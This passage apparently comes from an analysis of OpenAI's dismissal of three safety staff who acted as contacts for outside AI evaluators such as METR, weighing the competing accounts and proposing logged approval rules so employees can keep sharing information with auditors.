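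OpenAI said at the time that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" and broken its trust. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members involved* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company later described a pattern of misconduct, including several clear violations of its information-handling policies. OpenAI did not disclose the specific reasons or link the dismissals to METR or Hugging Face.

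Korbak did make that link. He said OpenAI told him, orally and not in writing, that it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said OpenAI's stated reason in her case was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said the company had given her this access for recruiting, and that its IT staff never removed it, although she asked them to when she no longer needed it.

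On 8 October, the three published a joint letter. They denied telling The Information about concerns over OpenAI's ability to monitor its Astra model, and denied any wrongdoing in their communication with METR. They said the dismissals were making current employees afraid to speak, and feared OpenAI might cite the dismissals as a reason to stop working with METR or to give outside evaluators less access.

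OpenAI has not published evidence of the violations, and Korbak's account of what he heard rests on his word alone. Even if he reports OpenAI's stated reason accurately, he may have shared something he shouldn't have. OpenAI could also have found a real breach of its rules and punished it more harshly because the information went to an outside evaluator. Wang's case may have had a different cause from Korbak's.

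OpenAI kept working with METR, so the worst of the three employees' fears did not come true. METR got a narrower assessment than it had proposed, but the dismissals may have had little to do with that. Balesni said that outside auditors were already negotiating with OpenAI over small improvements in access in the week he left, so by his account OpenAI was limiting access before he and his colleagues had gone.

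### The risk of being the contact

Korbak was a boundary spanner both by job title and in practice. Someone in his position has to work out what the evaluators need, find it and decide whether they are allowed to see it. In the Hugging Face investigation, the evaluators had six days on site to get through more than 1,000 very long transcripts, so their contact had little time to check each request. Refusing too much would hurt METR's report, and he could lose his job for sharing too much.

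METR had no say over whether Korbak kept his job, unlike the High Plains farmers, who had some say over their county educators' jobs. Only OpenAI employed Korbak, and it could decide afterwards whether he had shared too much. Whether or not its decision was justified, the next person in the role has a strong reason to be more cautious.

OpenAI could reduce this risk without giving METR a vote on personnel. It could write down in advance which types of material the contact can share, name a second person to approve doubtful cases within a day, and log each decision. OpenAI or the contact could then use the log to show whether the contact had followed the rules. Having two contacts would also help evaluators, because if one left, they could still reach the people they had met only through that contact.

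If employees know only that three people who worked on safety lost their jobs over sensitive information, their safest choice is to say less about everything, whether or not the three were guilty. Knowing exactly which rule somebody broke would let them avoid breaking it and keep talking to evaluators. OpenAI may have good legal or privacy reasons to withhold the details of a dismissal, but it could still tell staff what they can discuss with evaluators.

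So far, the evidence that staff have become more cautious comes mainly from the three people OpenAI dismissed, who have a stake in how others see the case. An anonymous survey could ask employees whether they would tell an assessor about a safety problem, and whether their answer had changed since September. Apollo could also publish how many unlisted employees approached it. A count of zero after four months would be hard to interpret, though, because employees might have had nothing to report or might not have wanted OpenAI to know they had reported something.
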